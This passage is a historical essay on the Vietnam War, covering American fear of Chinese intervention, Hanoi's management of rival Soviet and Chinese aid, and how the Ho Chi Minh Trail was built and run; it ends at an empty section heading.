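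Chinese and American forces sometimes shot at each other. On 9 April 1965 Chinese fighters attacked American navy aircraft southwest of Hainan, a large Chinese island in the Gulf of Tonkin, and in September they shot down an American F-104 fighter that had strayed over the island. Neither government let these clashes grow. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66*, an article in *The China Quarterly*, argues that the two governments had tacitly agreed to limit their involvement, communicating mainly through public signals and quite possibly through confidential messages too.

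### What the Americans held back from

The most important option Johnson refused was an invasion of North Vietnam. He also restricted the bombing. For most of Rolling Thunder, American aircraft had to stay out of a strip 25 to 30 nautical miles deep along the Chinese border. The strip kept pilots from straying into China, but it also protected the stretch of railway nearest the border, which carried Chinese and Soviet weapons. The Americans could attack the railways only farther south.

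Before the bombing began, a joint intelligence estimate of May 1964 suggested that China might enter the ground war if American strikes around Hanoi and Haiphong killed Chinese air-defence troops or sank Chinese ships. Karl Lowe, a former American infantry officer, notes in a 2014 article for HistoryNet that the estimate also judged that China "almost certainly" did not want to fight the United States. Some officials also worried that if Hanoi asked China for air cover, the Americans might have to choose between backing off and bombing airfields inside China.

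Washington considered mining Haiphong well before Nixon did it in 1972. In late 1965 *SNIE 10 12 65* assessed how the communist powers would react to a wider bombing programme that ended with mining the main ports, after enough warning for ships to leave. Johnson never approved the mining. Walton attributes this to fear of China, but Johnson also wanted to avoid sinking the many Soviet ships that used Haiphong.

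Fear of China explains even less about the missile sites, where the people most likely to die in an early raid were Soviet technicians. American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the first site under construction in April 1965, but Washington did not allow an attack until a missile had shot down a Phantom in July. Walton also thinks fear of China partly explains Kennedy's decision to seek a neutral Laos and Johnson's preference for gradual bombing over a sudden, heavy campaign.

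### How a threat deters

A patron's threat to intervene can deter escalation even if the patron will probably not carry it out. Suppose the stronger side would gain *G* by escalating, but sees a probability *p* that the patron would then enter the war and inflict a loss of *C* on it. The threat should deter the stronger side whenever *p* × *C* is greater than *G*.

For example, suppose Johnson valued the military gains from invading North Vietnam at 100 units and put the losses from a war with China at 500. The break-even chance of Chinese entry is then 100 divided by 500, or 20 percent. If he put the chance at 30 percent, the expected loss would be 150 and he should hold back, even though he thought China would probably stay out. A general who put it at 10 percent would expect a loss of only 50 and would recommend the invasion.

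The same calculation shows why the threat could prevent smaller steps. If bombing a railway near the border was worth only 10 units, a 2 percent chance of a war that did 500 units of harm would cancel the gain. China had never said it would fight over a railway, but Johnson did not know exactly what would make it fight, so he could not easily rule out a 2 percent chance. The vagueness of China's threats may have made each one less credible, as Cohen argued, but it also made more American actions look risky.

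The numbers are invented, and nobody in Washington is known to have made this calculation, but they help separate the disputes among historians. Some think Johnson overestimated the chance of Chinese entry, some think he overestimated how much harm it would do, and some think he underestimated what he could gain.

### Whether China would have fought

Chinese leaders debated the risk of war before the Americans escalated. In February 1962 Wang Jiaxiang, who ran the party's relations with foreign communists, urged his colleagues to guard against another war like Korea and to limit their aid to revolutions abroad. Mao rejected his advice as appeasement. Zhai reports that in May 1963 Liu Shaoqi told Ho he could treat China as his rear area if war came.

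Mao's own promises were stronger at first. On 24 June 1964 he told the North Vietnamese chief of staff, Van Tien Dung, that Chinese forces would cross the border as "volunteers" to help defend the North. A month later he told another Vietnamese delegation that if the Americans attacked, the matter would no longer be Vietnam's alone. After the American air strikes in August he became more cautious. He criticised his own General Staff for being too eager to send troops, and he asked Le Duan where the troops would operate and how they would overcome the language barrier. Le Duan gave no firm answers, and Mao said the troops would stay on the Chinese side of the border for the time being.

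On 9 January 1965 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that his earlier remarks about sending troops to Vietnam had been "empty talk". He said the Chinese liked to talk big but would not send troops. This is the best single piece of evidence that the threat was a bluff, but Mao was speaking to an American who would publish what he heard, at a time when Beijing wanted to avoid provoking an American attack, and he did send troops into North Vietnam that summer.

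China made its most specific promises in June 1965, when Dung visited Beijing. If the United States supported a South Vietnamese invasion of the North with ships and aircraft, China would respond with its own navy and air force. If American ground troops invaded, Chinese troops would serve as Hanoi's strategic reserve and counterattack if necessary. Because these promises were secret, they could not deter Washington, but they are better evidence of China's intentions than its editorials are. They are not conclusive, since China declined the next month to send the pilots Hanoi had requested.

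Beijing also spent too much on preparing for war to have been bluffing. In 1964 Mao began the Third Front, a programme to build heavy industry far inland, where it could survive an attack on the coast. The programme continued until 1971 and slowed China's economic growth. The Chinese also built airfields just north of the Vietnamese border and moved MiG-19 fighters to the area. Their base at Yen Bai grew to include nearly 200 buildings and a large runway. Allen Whiting thought the base could shelter North Vietnam's leaders if they lost Hanoi, and Walton adds that it could also have served Chinese troops.

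The Third Front was a defence of China, though, and Mao could have built it without meaning to fight for Hanoi. Villard's account for HistoryNet draws on research that Chinese scholars began to publish in the mid-1990s. It says that if the Americans had invaded only the southern part of North Vietnam, China would have given Hanoi as much material aid as it needed, but North Vietnamese troops would have done the fighting. Mao was prepared to send combat units if the Americans moved into the northern part or bombed southern China. Villard concludes that Chinese intervention was likely if an American army approached Hanoi.

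This broadly fits Cohen's 1965 analysis. An advance on Hanoi probably would have met his second condition, but a landing just north of the demilitarised zone would not have if the People's Army could contain it.

### The case that Washington deterred itself

Walton's main complaint is that American leaders applied the lesson of Korea to Vietnam, where it did not fit. In 1950 China's main industrial base lay in Manchuria, less than 200 kilometres from the Korean border in places. Zhou later told an American general, Alexander Haig, that China had feared an American advance on Beijing from Korea while Chinese Nationalist troops landed from Taiwan. Northern Vietnam offered no comparable route, since China's capital and most of its industry were far away. Unlike in 1950, Chinese leaders in the mid-1960s also could not count on the Soviet Union to protect their northern border.

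Walton also argues that China could not have done much damage. In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated that thirteen Chinese and nine North Vietnamese divisions could be supplied for an opening offensive in the dry season, supported by about 400 Chinese fighters and 125 light bombers. By comparison, China had sent some thirty divisions into Korea by the end of November 1950. The Chinese army had since lost many of its experienced officers to political purges, and in June 1965 it abolished ranks. The Chiefs doubted that China would commit large ground units at all, but thought it might offer Hanoi fighter aircraft, volunteers and anti-aircraft units, the last of which it did send.

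Walton thinks Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, ignored such estimates because they already disliked escalation, and the risk of Chinese intervention gave them a respectable reason to refuse it. Johnson privately imagined "two hundred million Chinese coming down those trails". Walton also cites a March 1966 poll in which 73 percent of Americans wanted to keep fighting even if China sent large numbers of troops. But the question was hypothetical, and support for the Korean War had fallen once casualties mounted.

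Lowe argues for a more modest operation. In 1965, he says, the United States should have gathered its divisions in the far north of South Vietnam and openly prepared to invade the narrow southern part of North Vietnam or neighbouring Laos. Hanoi would then have had to keep troops at home to guard its coast and passes. He quotes several North Vietnamese generals who feared this. One, Le Trong Tan, thought a single American division landed near Dong Hoi, a short distance north of the demilitarised zone, could have been "lethal" because China would have stood by.

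Some of Lowe's evidence about China is weaker. He says that Beijing cancelled its military agreement with Hanoi in mid-1964, which is hard to reconcile with the promises Mao was making that summer. Vietnamese generals who wrote after the two countries fell out also had a motive to describe China as faithless. But Tan's prediction agrees with the threshold Villard reports, which makes the limited operation the strongest part of the critics' case.

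The main reply is that Johnson could not have known China's threshold for intervening. Chinese scholars published it thirty years later, and in 1965 Zhou was telling foreign leaders that any ground attack across the 17th parallel would bring China in. A limited invasion might also have expanded. In Korea the Americans had first meant only to restore the southern state, but success tempted them to go north. An American army winning at Dong Hoi would have faced the same temptation. If it had stopped there, it would have had to hold the ground against the North Vietnamese army for as long as the war lasted.

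Walton concedes that American concern about Chinese intervention was justified and that China would probably have fought if the Americans had occupied the Red River Delta in 1965. He thinks the United States could have beaten the Chinese force, but even a victory on the Korean model could have added tens of thousands of deaths to the more than 58,000 Americans killed in the war. The Joint Chiefs had also warned that China and the Soviet Union would tend to set aside their quarrel if Moscow thought the communist governments in Hanoi and Beijing were in danger.

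The critics' case is stronger from late 1966, when the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his own party establishment, brought China close to civil war. In August 1967 Johnson began to test how much China would tolerate by approving strikes on several targets inside the border strip. Later that month China shot down two American navy bombers that had strayed into its airspace, but it did not widen the war. Johnson could probably have attacked the border railways sooner, but an advance on Hanoi would still have been much riskier.

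## How Hanoi kept aid coming from two rival patrons

By 1964 the Soviet Union and China were bitter enemies, but Hanoi needed both. China's army discouraged an American invasion of North Vietnam, and Soviet missiles increased American losses in the bombing. Most Soviet weapons also crossed China by train.

### Why each patron feared losing Hanoi

The Sino-Soviet split grew out of a secret speech in February 1956, in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin. Mao thought the speech was a serious error. The two parties then quarreled over peaceful coexistence with the West, over nuclear weapons and over which of them should lead the world's communists. Moscow stopped sharing nuclear technology with China in 1959. In 1963 it signed a test-ban treaty with the United States and Britain, which Chinese officials saw as an attempt to keep China from building a nuclear bomb.

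Khrushchev gave North Vietnam little help because Ho would not side with him against China. His colleagues removed him on 14 October 1964, and two days later China tested its first nuclear bomb. Zhou Enlai went to Moscow in November to find out whether the new leaders would change course. By the Chinese account, the Soviet defence minister told a Chinese marshal at a reception that the Chinese ought to get rid of Mao, as the Soviets had done with Khrushchev.

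The new leader, Leonid Brezhnev, changed course on Vietnam. Khoo (2010), in *Breaking the Ring of Encirclement*, describes him as using aid to drive a wedge between Hanoi and Beijing. Brezhnev stopped asking Hanoi to choose sides, offered it far more aid, and proposed "united action" with China to deliver it. Whenever Mao refused, the Vietnamese could see that China was the obstacle.

China's leaders feared encirclement. The Soviet Union signed a treaty with Mongolia in January 1966 and then stationed troops along the Mongolian border with China. If Hanoi became a Soviet client, China would face Soviet power in the south as well. Soviet leaders had less at stake geographically, but Mao was accusing them of betraying revolution, and abandoning a communist state while the United States was bombing it would have proved him right. *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split*, a chapter in the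 Cambridge history, argues that each government saw the war as a chance to show that it was a credible ally and its rival was not.

### The bidding of 1965

Vietnam's foreign ministry claimed in 1979 that Deng Xiaoping, then general secretary of the Chinese party, had secretly offered in late 1964 to greatly increase China's aid if Hanoi refused aid from Moscow. Hanoi turned him down. The claim dates from the year the two countries went to war, but it fits what Zhou told Pham Van Dong, the North Vietnamese premier, in October 1965, that it would be better to do without Soviet aid.

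Soviet premier Aleksei Kosygin arrived in Hanoi in February 1965 with a team of missile experts. That July the Soviet Union signed another aid agreement, and China answered the next day with one billion yuan for economic and technical assistance. China also gave Hanoi $20 million and 85 million rubles from its scarce foreign reserves to buy equipment that Chinese factories could not make. According to Shao and Zhang, the two aid agreements China had signed in 1964 were worth only $1 million and 10 million rubles.

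Soviet aid grew just as sharply. Khoo cites estimates by the historian Douglas Pike that Moscow gave $125–190 million in military aid from 1960 to 1964 and $1.4–1.8 billion from 1965 to 1968, an increase from at most $38 million a year to at least $350 million. Economic aid roughly tripled, from about $80 million a year to $230–250 million.

It is unclear which patron gave more at first. According to figures from the Russian historian Ilya Gaiduk, which Khoo also cites, China provided 45 percent of all communist aid from 1965 to the beginning of 1967 and the Soviet Union provided 37 percent. The CIA put China's share at less than a quarter for nearly the same period. The two estimates may be based on different prices for the goods.

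Rivalry cannot explain the whole increase, since the Americans began bombing North Vietnam in the same months and both patrons would probably have sent more aid anyway. The best evidence that the patrons were competing with each other is the timing of China's July grant, and that China, a poor country, gave away foreign currency.

### Soviet trains on Chinese railways

Hanoi prepared for the Soviet weapons at once. On 13 February 1965 it asked the international commission that monitored the Geneva agreement to withdraw its inspection teams, including those at the two railheads on the Chinese border. But the weapons did not come. On 25 February the Soviets asked for an air corridor across China, and Beijing refused three days later. *The Sino-Soviet Dispute on Aid to North Vietnam (1965-1968)*, a CIA study (Gelman, 1968), attributes the refusal partly to fear of provoking the Americans and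 partly to fear that Soviet crews would spy on China.

The Soviet and Chinese governments argued throughout March about sending weapons by train. China demanded the right to inspect all the weapons, and the Soviets reluctantly agreed. A longer version of Gelman's study quotes a Soviet lecturer who admitted that Moscow had begun sending shipments without the necessary Chinese clearances, which probably led to rumours that China had seized a whole trainload.

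China and the Soviet Union signed a secret two-year agreement on 30 March. China would carry military goods free of charge, but only the types of weapon on an agreed list, and only up to a fixed tonnage each month. The Soviets had to submit a transport plan at least 30 days before a shipment reached China. Any new type of weapon needed a supplementary agreement, which China would not sign until it had checked that Hanoi wanted the weapon. This gave Beijing a chance to talk the Vietnamese out of accepting each Soviet offer.

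Chinese inspectors reportedly opened every crate and took every weapon apart, which could delay a train for days. Qiao Guanhua, a Chinese deputy foreign minister, said in 1966 that the inspections helped Hanoi because China could tell it how good the equipment was. The Soviets complained that parts were missing afterwards, especially from missiles. They also had to assume that China would copy whatever it examined.

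The table lists the main delays and refusals that Gelman found. He relied heavily on what communist officials told foreigners and one another, so the reasons for them are less certain than the events.

| Date | What China stopped | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 1965 | 30 transport aircraft with anti-aircraft guns and ammunition | Fear of American reaction and Soviet spying |
| March 1965 | All Soviet military aid | Dispute over inspection |
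| Autumn 1965 | 10 military workshops and 40 anti-aircraft guns | No supplementary agreement |
| January–February 1967 | Military trains | Pressure on Hanoi not to negotiate |
| May 1967 | Six aircraft, apparently carrying crated MiGs | Suspicion of Soviet motives |
| September 1967 | Trainloads of missiles, for a month | Disorder on Chinese railways |
| June 1968 | Trainloads of missiles | Disorder on Chinese railways |

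The first missile crews also caused trouble. In the spring of 1965 Moscow proposed sending eight missile battalions and 4,000 men through China. The Chinese objected, but insisted that Hanoi was the one that did not want the men. A correspondent for the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* told visiting Italian communists in May that Hanoi had indeed refused to let Soviet crews operate the missiles, because it did not want to alienate China. As the bombing grew heavier, the Vietnamese changed their minds and persuaded Beijing to let a limited number through. Gelman thinks Chinese pressure was at least partly why no missile was fired before 24 July.

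From the autumn of 1966, North Vietnamese officials took responsibility for Soviet weapons at the Chinese border, but this ended the delays for only a few months. In late January 1967 Chinese crowds besieged the Soviet embassy in Beijing, and North Vietnamese diplomats began to complain of new delays. Hanoi had just moved closer to accepting talks with Washington. The pressure eased in the second week of February, when Hanoi told Beijing that it would reject President Johnson's latest offer. Gelman conjectures that China was trying to prevent negotiations by threatening to cut off Soviet aid.

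The governments renewed the rail agreement that March. In a party document, the Soviets complained that China would carry only 9,000 to 10,000 tons of military freight a month, less than a third of what Hanoi required. Gelman acknowledges that the railways may not have been able to carry more.

The later delays were probably not deliberate. During the Cultural Revolution, factions of Red Guards, Mao's young militants, ambushed trains bound for Vietnam and stole weapons, including some of China's own aid, to fight one another. Zhou complained in May 1968 that traffic was at a standstill at Liuzhou, on the main line to Vietnam. In July, after complaints from Hanoi, Mao endorsed an order to clear the railways and return the stolen goods, and soldiers escorted three urgent trains south.

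China was stricter about flights. It never let more than two Soviet transport aircraft cross at a time, and from the summer of 1967 it let through almost none.

The Chinese often pointed out that the Soviets could avoid China by sending weapons to Haiphong by sea, but the Soviets feared a clash with the American navy. They asked to unload at Chinese ports instead, and China refused. In a 1966 letter, the Soviet party accused the Chinese of wanting to "observe the battle of the tigers while seated on the hill".

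### The weapons Moscow withheld

Moscow withheld some of the weapons Hanoi wanted. The clearest case is the Komar, a small patrol boat that fired guided missiles at ships. Moscow apparently promised some in late 1964, then changed its mind once regular American bombing began. It had supplied Komars or the similar Osa to about a dozen other countries, but a North Vietnamese attack on an American aircraft carrier could have drawn the Soviet Union into the war.

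The boats would have had to travel to Haiphong as deck cargo, where the Americans could see them. The Soviets offered to hand them over in a Chinese port, but China again refused. The refusal let Moscow blame Beijing for a decision Moscow probably wanted to make anyway.

The evidence about coastal missiles is weaker. Japanese communists in Hanoi said that Moscow had refused to supply even short-range ones (20 to 40 nautical miles). A Czechoslovak source reported that the Soviets had withheld certain aircraft, and Gelman guesses that these included an advanced fighter-bomber that Moscow did not want Chinese inspectors to see. China was building missile boats and coastal missiles by 1968, but it had not given Hanoi any either.

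Gelman concluded in September 1968 that the Sino-Soviet dispute had hardly affected the war in the South. Delays and refusals mainly concerned advanced equipment for defending the North, and most lasted only weeks or months. He thought they had probably weakened North Vietnam's air and coastal defences briefly, but he could not link any drop in missile firings to a late train. The finding is plausible because the forces in the South fought mainly with light weapons, many of them Chinese. It covers only the years before Hanoi began sending large numbers of Soviet tanks and heavy guns south.

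### Whether aid bought obedience

China tried several times to influence how Hanoi fought. In September 1965 its defence minister, Lin Biao, published a long article urging revolutionaries to rely on themselves and fight a protracted, defensive war. In May 1966 Le Duan told an army conference that the Vietnamese had always taken the offensive. That spring he also called the Soviet Union his "second motherland" at a party congress in Moscow. A Soviet diplomat reported that China cut its aid to North Vietnam during the congress and that the Vietnamese saw the cut as retaliation. When Deng asked in April why he was so afraid of displeasing the Soviets, Le Duan replied that he thought their help was partly sincere.

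The quarrel over peace talks was more serious. On 3 April 1968, after the Tet Offensive, Hanoi announced without consulting Beijing that it was willing to talk to Washington. Zhou told Pham Van Dong that Hanoi had compromised too easily, and in June he told another North Vietnamese delegation that the Soviets had trapped them.

China kept promising large amounts of aid for the rest of 1968, including one package of 770 million yuan, but it released only 50 million of that package by the end of the year. Hanoi received 240 million yuan in total from China's 1968 commitments. Shao and Zhang suggest that Beijing may have meant the unpaid promises as a reward if Hanoi followed its advice. Hanoi kept negotiating, and in November 1968 Mao gave way and approved a policy of fighting while negotiating. In 1969 China offered 470 million yuan less than the year before, and its arms deliveries also fell.

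The cuts may not all have been punishment. China's economy was in disorder, the bombing of the North stopped that autumn, and Hanoi needed fewer weapons while its forces recovered from Tet. But if China meant the cuts to stop the talks, they failed. Soviet aid could replace much of what China withheld, and every cut pushed Hanoi further towards Moscow, which Beijing most wanted to prevent.

Chinese aid rose again as Beijing moved closer to the United States. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and Mao now feared the Soviet Union more than the Americans. In September 1970 he praised the Paris talks and told Pham Van Dong that China must give the Vietnamese what they wanted. Beijing promised 1.2 billion yuan and $60 million for 1971. After Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, visited Beijing in July 1971, Hanoi asked China to cancel Nixon's planned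 visit. China refused, but in September it promised 1.8 billion yuan and $80 million for 1972.

By Shao and Zhang's count, Chinese aid rose from 508 million yuan in 1970 to 2.23 billion in 1972, then fell to 1.55 billion in 1973. Their total for 1971–1973 is about 5.5 billion. The Chinese historian Li Danhui, quoted in a 2013 article on the Vietnamese site Nghiên cứu quốc tế, puts the total for those three years at 9 billion. The counts may differ because they include different amounts of military aid, but both show that China did not abandon Hanoi for Washington.

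China's motive is less certain. Shao and Zhang, like Hanoi at the time, see the money as compensation for China's opening to Nixon. The historian Kosal Path traces the renewed generosity to the American escalation of spring 1970, when the war spread into Cambodia. That was more than a year before Kissinger's trip, so the opening cannot have been the only cause.

### The summits and the mining of 1972

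Nixon hoped that better relations with Moscow and Beijing would lead them to restrain Hanoi. *Henry Kissinger's Negotiation Campaign to End the Vietnam War* (Sebenius and Kogan, 2016) describes the two capitals as separate fronts in Kissinger's effort to reach a settlement.

At first, Nixon's plans to visit Beijing and Moscow helped protect Hanoi's forces from American bombing. Hanoi's leaders had begun planning a large offensive in May 1971, and new Soviet heavy artillery, anti-tank missiles and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles started arriving in November. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, saw the build-up and asked to bomb the troops as they assembled. Randolph, in *The Easter Offensive and the Second Air War*, reports that the White House refused, partly to avoid disrupting the visits, which were set for February 1972 in Beijing and May in Moscow. Kissinger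 turned down a second request in mid-March. The offensive began on 30 March, with more than 200 Soviet-made tanks.

On 8 May Nixon announced the mining of Haiphong and other ports, a step Johnson had avoided, while American aircraft bombed the North on a scale not seen since 1968. Five years earlier, the Czechoslovak defence minister had told his officials that the Soviet navy had orders to escort merchant ships and sweep mines if the Americans blockaded Haiphong. Gelman thought Moscow had probably only drawn up plans and would probably not carry them out. The Soviet navy did not challenge the minefields, and Brezhnev received Nixon in Moscow two weeks after the announcement.

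China's leaders thought Hanoi should have asked the Soviets to deal with the mines, but they sent their poorly equipped navy to sweep the approaches to Haiphong. Their 159-kilometre pipeline from Guangxi carried about 160,000 gallons of fuel a day from the end of May, and in June they added 207 million yuan and $20 million in cash. Soviet goods could still come by rail, so the mining made supply slower and more dependent on China but did not stop it.

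Le Duan blamed Beijing for the bombing and accused it of throwing Nixon a life buoy when he had almost drowned. The complaint had some merit, because Nixon could mine the ports with much less fear of war than Johnson had felt. Still, neither China nor the Soviet Union made its aid conditional on ending the offensive.

Moscow and Beijing both pressed Hanoi to compromise. Chinese leaders advised it to be flexible about Nguyen Van Thieu, the South Vietnamese president, whose removal it had been demanding. In October 1972 Hanoi and Washington reached a draft agreement that left Thieu in office. When Thieu objected and the deal seemed about to collapse, Moscow and Beijing urged Hanoi and Washington to complete it, according to the introduction to an extract from Lien-Hang Nguyen's *Hanoi's War*.

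The pressure may have helped, but battlefield events explain the concession at least as well. Hanoi had lost about 100,000 men in the offensive and had concluded that it could not win while American forces remained. It also got what it most needed from an agreement, a complete American withdrawal that left its own troops in the South.

### Who controlled whom

Most historians of the alliance agree that Hanoi made its own strategy. Nguyen gives much of the credit to Le Duan, who, she argues, outmanoeuvred both superpowers and his rivals at home. Gaiduk finds that the Soviets armed Hanoi while secretly urging it to negotiate, because they feared a wider war. Lorenz Lüthi writes that China's leaders wanted better relations with Washington but feared looking like traitors, so they paid for whatever strategy Hanoi chose. Shao and Zhang go furthest, finding no evidence that Chinese aid influenced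 Hanoi's decisions and concluding that Hanoi skilfully manipulated Beijing.

That is probably too strong. Chinese pressure seems to have made Hanoi hesitate over Soviet missile crews in 1965, and it may have discouraged talks in early 1967. But these cases concern timing and methods. Neither patron could make Hanoi obey on the large questions of whether to attack, when to negotiate and whether to unify the country.

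At Geneva in 1954, Ho's party gave way to China on the border, the elections and Laos. It had its own reasons to settle, but it also had only one major supplier, and Moscow supported China's position. In 1968 Hanoi could defy Beijing because Moscow would keep supplying it. This suggests that Hanoi had more freedom with two competing patrons than it would have had with one, even though their rivalry sometimes stopped the trains carrying aid.

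Khoo agrees that Hanoi benefited at first, but he stresses that each increase in Soviet aid made China more hostile, which left Hanoi more dependent on Moscow. To test whether the Soviet Union caused this hostility, he looks at Laos, where China and Vietnam had competing interests of their own. They cooperated there until September 1968, when the leader of the Pathet Lao, under Vietnamese pressure, asked China's representative to leave. Since the trouble came only after Hanoi had moved closer to Moscow, Khoo blames the Sino-Soviet split. The break in Laos was only partial, because Chinese soldiers kept building roads in the north of the country until 1978.

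### From ally to enemy

After the Paris agreement of January 1973, Chinese leaders wanted Hanoi to wait five to ten years before trying to unify Vietnam. Hanoi promised not to hurry and asked for 8.1 billion yuan in aid for 1974, but China gave it 2.5 billion. Beijing also tried to send aid directly to the Provisional Revolutionary Government in the South, as if it were a separate state, but backed down when Hanoi protested.

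In 1973 Zhou promised Le Duan that Chinese aid would not change for five years. In August 1974 he told a North Vietnamese vice premier that Vietnam had been taking nearly half of all China's foreign aid and that it was time to stop. China still signed one more large aid agreement, for 1975, the year Hanoi conquered the South. When Hanoi asked for more in August 1975, the Chinese replied that Hanoi had captured plenty of weapons from Saigon. In September they offered 100 million yuan for the following year, but as a loan.

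With the Americans gone, Hanoi no longer had to hide its distrust of China. The two governments quarrelled over their border and Vietnam's treatment of its ethnic Chinese residents. In 1978 Vietnam signed a treaty of alliance with the Soviet Union, which gave China the hostile southern neighbour that Zhou had feared. Chinese troops invaded northern Vietnam in February 1979.

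## How the Ho Chi Minh Trail was built and run

Soviet and Chinese aid reached North Vietnam by train and ship, but the North Vietnamese had to carry it to South Vietnam themselves. They used porters at first, and later bicycles, trucks, rivers and pipelines. From the early 1960s most of the route lay in Laos.

### Porters and bicycles

On 19 May 1959 Hanoi's military leaders set up Group 559, the army unit that built, ran and defended the trail, and numbered it for the month and year. In *Truong Son Strategic Transportation Line* (National Defence Journal, 2019), Nguyen Huy Thuc, a colonel at the Vietnam Military History Institute, writes that the group began with 440 men. A retired general told VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster, that there were 500, most of them southerners.

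Vo Bam, the officer in charge, first planned only to leave supplies just north of the demilitarised zone for the southern insurgents to collect. Nalty (2005) reports in *The War against Trucks* that the insurgents' leaders objected because they did not have enough men to fight and also smuggle weapons past South Vietnamese patrols. Group 559 therefore had to carry the weapons through the mountains for them.

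The porters avoided existing paths and had orders to leave no tracks and make no cooking smoke. They made their first delivery on 13 August, according to *The Legendary Ho Chi Minh Trail*, an article from Thang Long Imperial Citadel, a heritage site in Hanoi. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005) reports that each man carried four rifles or a 44-pound box of ammunition, and that the porters later used bicycles with stronger suspension and wider handlebars, which could carry 400 pounds or more.

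The first route crossed Route 9, a road just south of the demilitarised zone. In 1960 the South Vietnamese found weapons that porters had left there and stepped up patrols. Group 559 responded by moving the trail west over the mountains into Laos. Nalty dates the move to 1960, and the other accounts to 1961.

The porters in Laos worked in relays. The CIA's *Communist Infiltration of Men and Supplies into South Vietnam*, written in early 1965, describes nearly 2,000 of them at some 40 stations, half a day's walk apart. A porter could take a load to the next station and return the same day. If each station had 50 porters and each porter carried 44 pounds, the relay moved about one ton a day, or 400 tons a year. That rate fits the official Vietnamese total of just over 2,500 tons delivered between 1959 and 1964.

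The Thang Long article gives much higher figures for 1962 alone, with 961 tons of weapons and 7,800 tons of rice. Most of the rice presumably fed the porters and the soldiers walking south. Group 559 had to bring its own food because farmers in the Lao mountains grew little more than they ate. It also had to bring medicine for malaria.

Until 1965 Hanoi also sent weapons by sea, especially to the far south, at first in wooden boats disguised as fishing craft. From March 1965 American and South Vietnamese patrols made this much harder, though they could not stop it completely because some 50,000 registered boats used the South Vietnamese coast. The communists then depended mainly on the trail and, from 1966, on a second route through a Cambodian port.

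### Why Hanoi could use Laos

The United States and North Vietnam signed the 1962 Geneva agreement on the neutrality of Laos, which required foreign troops to leave. The Americans withdrew their troops, but North Vietnam withdrew only a token number and left about 6,000 men behind. By mid-1966, American intelligence estimated that North Vietnam had 17,000 to 20,000 troops in Laos.

The Lao government was too weak to expel the North Vietnamese. It was already fighting the Pathet Lao in the north, and the communists had long been strong in the panhandle, the narrow southern part of the country beside Vietnam. Few people lived in the mountains there, and none could threaten Group 559.

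Neutrality therefore restricted the Americans more than the North Vietnamese. President Johnson had promised in his 1964 election campaign not to widen the war. He sent aircraft and small raiding parties into Laos, but kept them secret and would not send an army. Hanoi was just as secretive. In March 1971 its army newspaper ran a long series about the trail that never mentioned Laos.

The agreement was only one reason American divisions stayed out. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, wanted to block the trail on the ground, but he did not have enough battalions to do that and fight throughout South Vietnam.

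### Roads for trucks

In the dry season of 1963–64 a People's Army colonel walked the trail and wrote a report that strengthened the case for sending northern troops to the South. But porters could not supply thousands of soldiers, so in 1964 Group 559 began building truck roads with Soviet and Chinese machinery. By the end of the year it had 781 kilometres of them.

Trucks entered Laos mainly through the Mu Gia and Ban Karai passes. Observers counted 2,294 trucks at Mu Gia between December 1964 and May 1965. *North Vietnamese Military Potential for Fighting in South Vietnam* (1966), a US intelligence estimate, reported about 400 trucks working on the Lao roads in the following dry season. American analysts put the number of trucks at about 3,375 in spring 1971.

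By 1975 the trail had five main north–south routes and 21 cross routes. The official Vietnamese total is nearly 17,000 kilometres of motor road and over 3,000 kilometres of footpath. The historian John Prados gives a similar total of about 12,000 miles (19,300 kilometres). Many of the roads ran parallel, so a truckload travelled only a small part of that distance. In 1972 a North Vietnamese general put the network at only about 4,000 miles (6,400 kilometres), including rivers. He may have counted fewer minor roads, or Group 559 may have built many more roads after the ceasefire.

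### How a load travelled south

Group 559 divided the trail among military stations called *binh tram*, each in charge of one stretch. There were nearly 30 in 1970. In April of that year, the Americans intercepted a message from the group's headquarters to Binh Tram 33. The NSA's *559th Transportation Group Issues Communique* reproduces it.

A load of ammunition moved south roughly as follows:

1. In the late afternoon, loaded trucks gathered at a station, and its staff arranged them in a convoy.
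2. The convoy left soon after nightfall. The drivers covered the same stretch every night and knew it well enough to drive with little or no light.
3. If bombs had blocked the road, the trucks took a bypass.
4. At about three in the morning, the drivers began looking for a place to park. They unloaded and hid the trucks before sunrise.
5. Drivers from the next station took the load onward.
6. Near the South Vietnamese border, porters, cyclists and pack animals carried it to the troops.

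This system required many trucks for a modest flow of supplies, because each ton had to travel on a series of trucks and some trucks were always under repair. The 400 trucks of 1965–66 delivered at least 35 to 40 tons a day to the border area, or about one ton a day for every ten trucks.

A reporter for the army newspaper travelled with the convoys in 1971 and described the trip in articles that the CIA (1971) circulated in translation. He wrote that he counted more than 50 trucks before one departure and found singers entertaining the drivers. When he reached a station at dawn, the staff already knew he was on board.

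At headquarters he attended a daily briefing in front of a wall map six metres high. The officer responsible for roads knew how many bombs had hit each one, how much earth the crews needed to repair it and when they had finished. The signals officer reported that his men had handled nearly 600 radio messages in 24 hours and mended 286 breaks in the telephone lines.

The reporter also described how Group 559 used bypasses. When American aircraft kept one road closed, soldiers carried fuel past the break on their shoulders so that trucks on the far side could keep going, and some of them died doing it. The commander ordered a second road, which the Americans took weeks to find, and had a third begun while trucks were using the second. Colonel Xuan Van Tien, who had supervised parts of the trail for ten years, told the Los Angeles Times in 1994, "They bombed, and we went another way." The reporter's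 articles are propaganda, and their claims that stations far exceeded their quotas prove little, but their account of bypasses is more reliable because it agrees with American reports.

By spring 1971 the Americans believed there were about 5,000 truck parks, depots and transfer points hidden along the roads in southern Laos. The repair gangs included army engineers, and American intelligence thought in 1966 that up to five civilian labourers, many of them part-time, helped each engineer. Anti-aircraft guns protected the passes, depots and busiest roads. The Americans estimated that there were about 650 of these guns in spring 1971, after Group 559 had sent others to fight a South Vietnamese invasion.

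Most soldiers walked south on separate paths that had their own stations, and the journey could take ten weeks. One defector said his group of about 300 had travelled on foot and by boat from southern Laos deep into Cambodia without seeing a tyre track.

### Rain, rivers and pipelines

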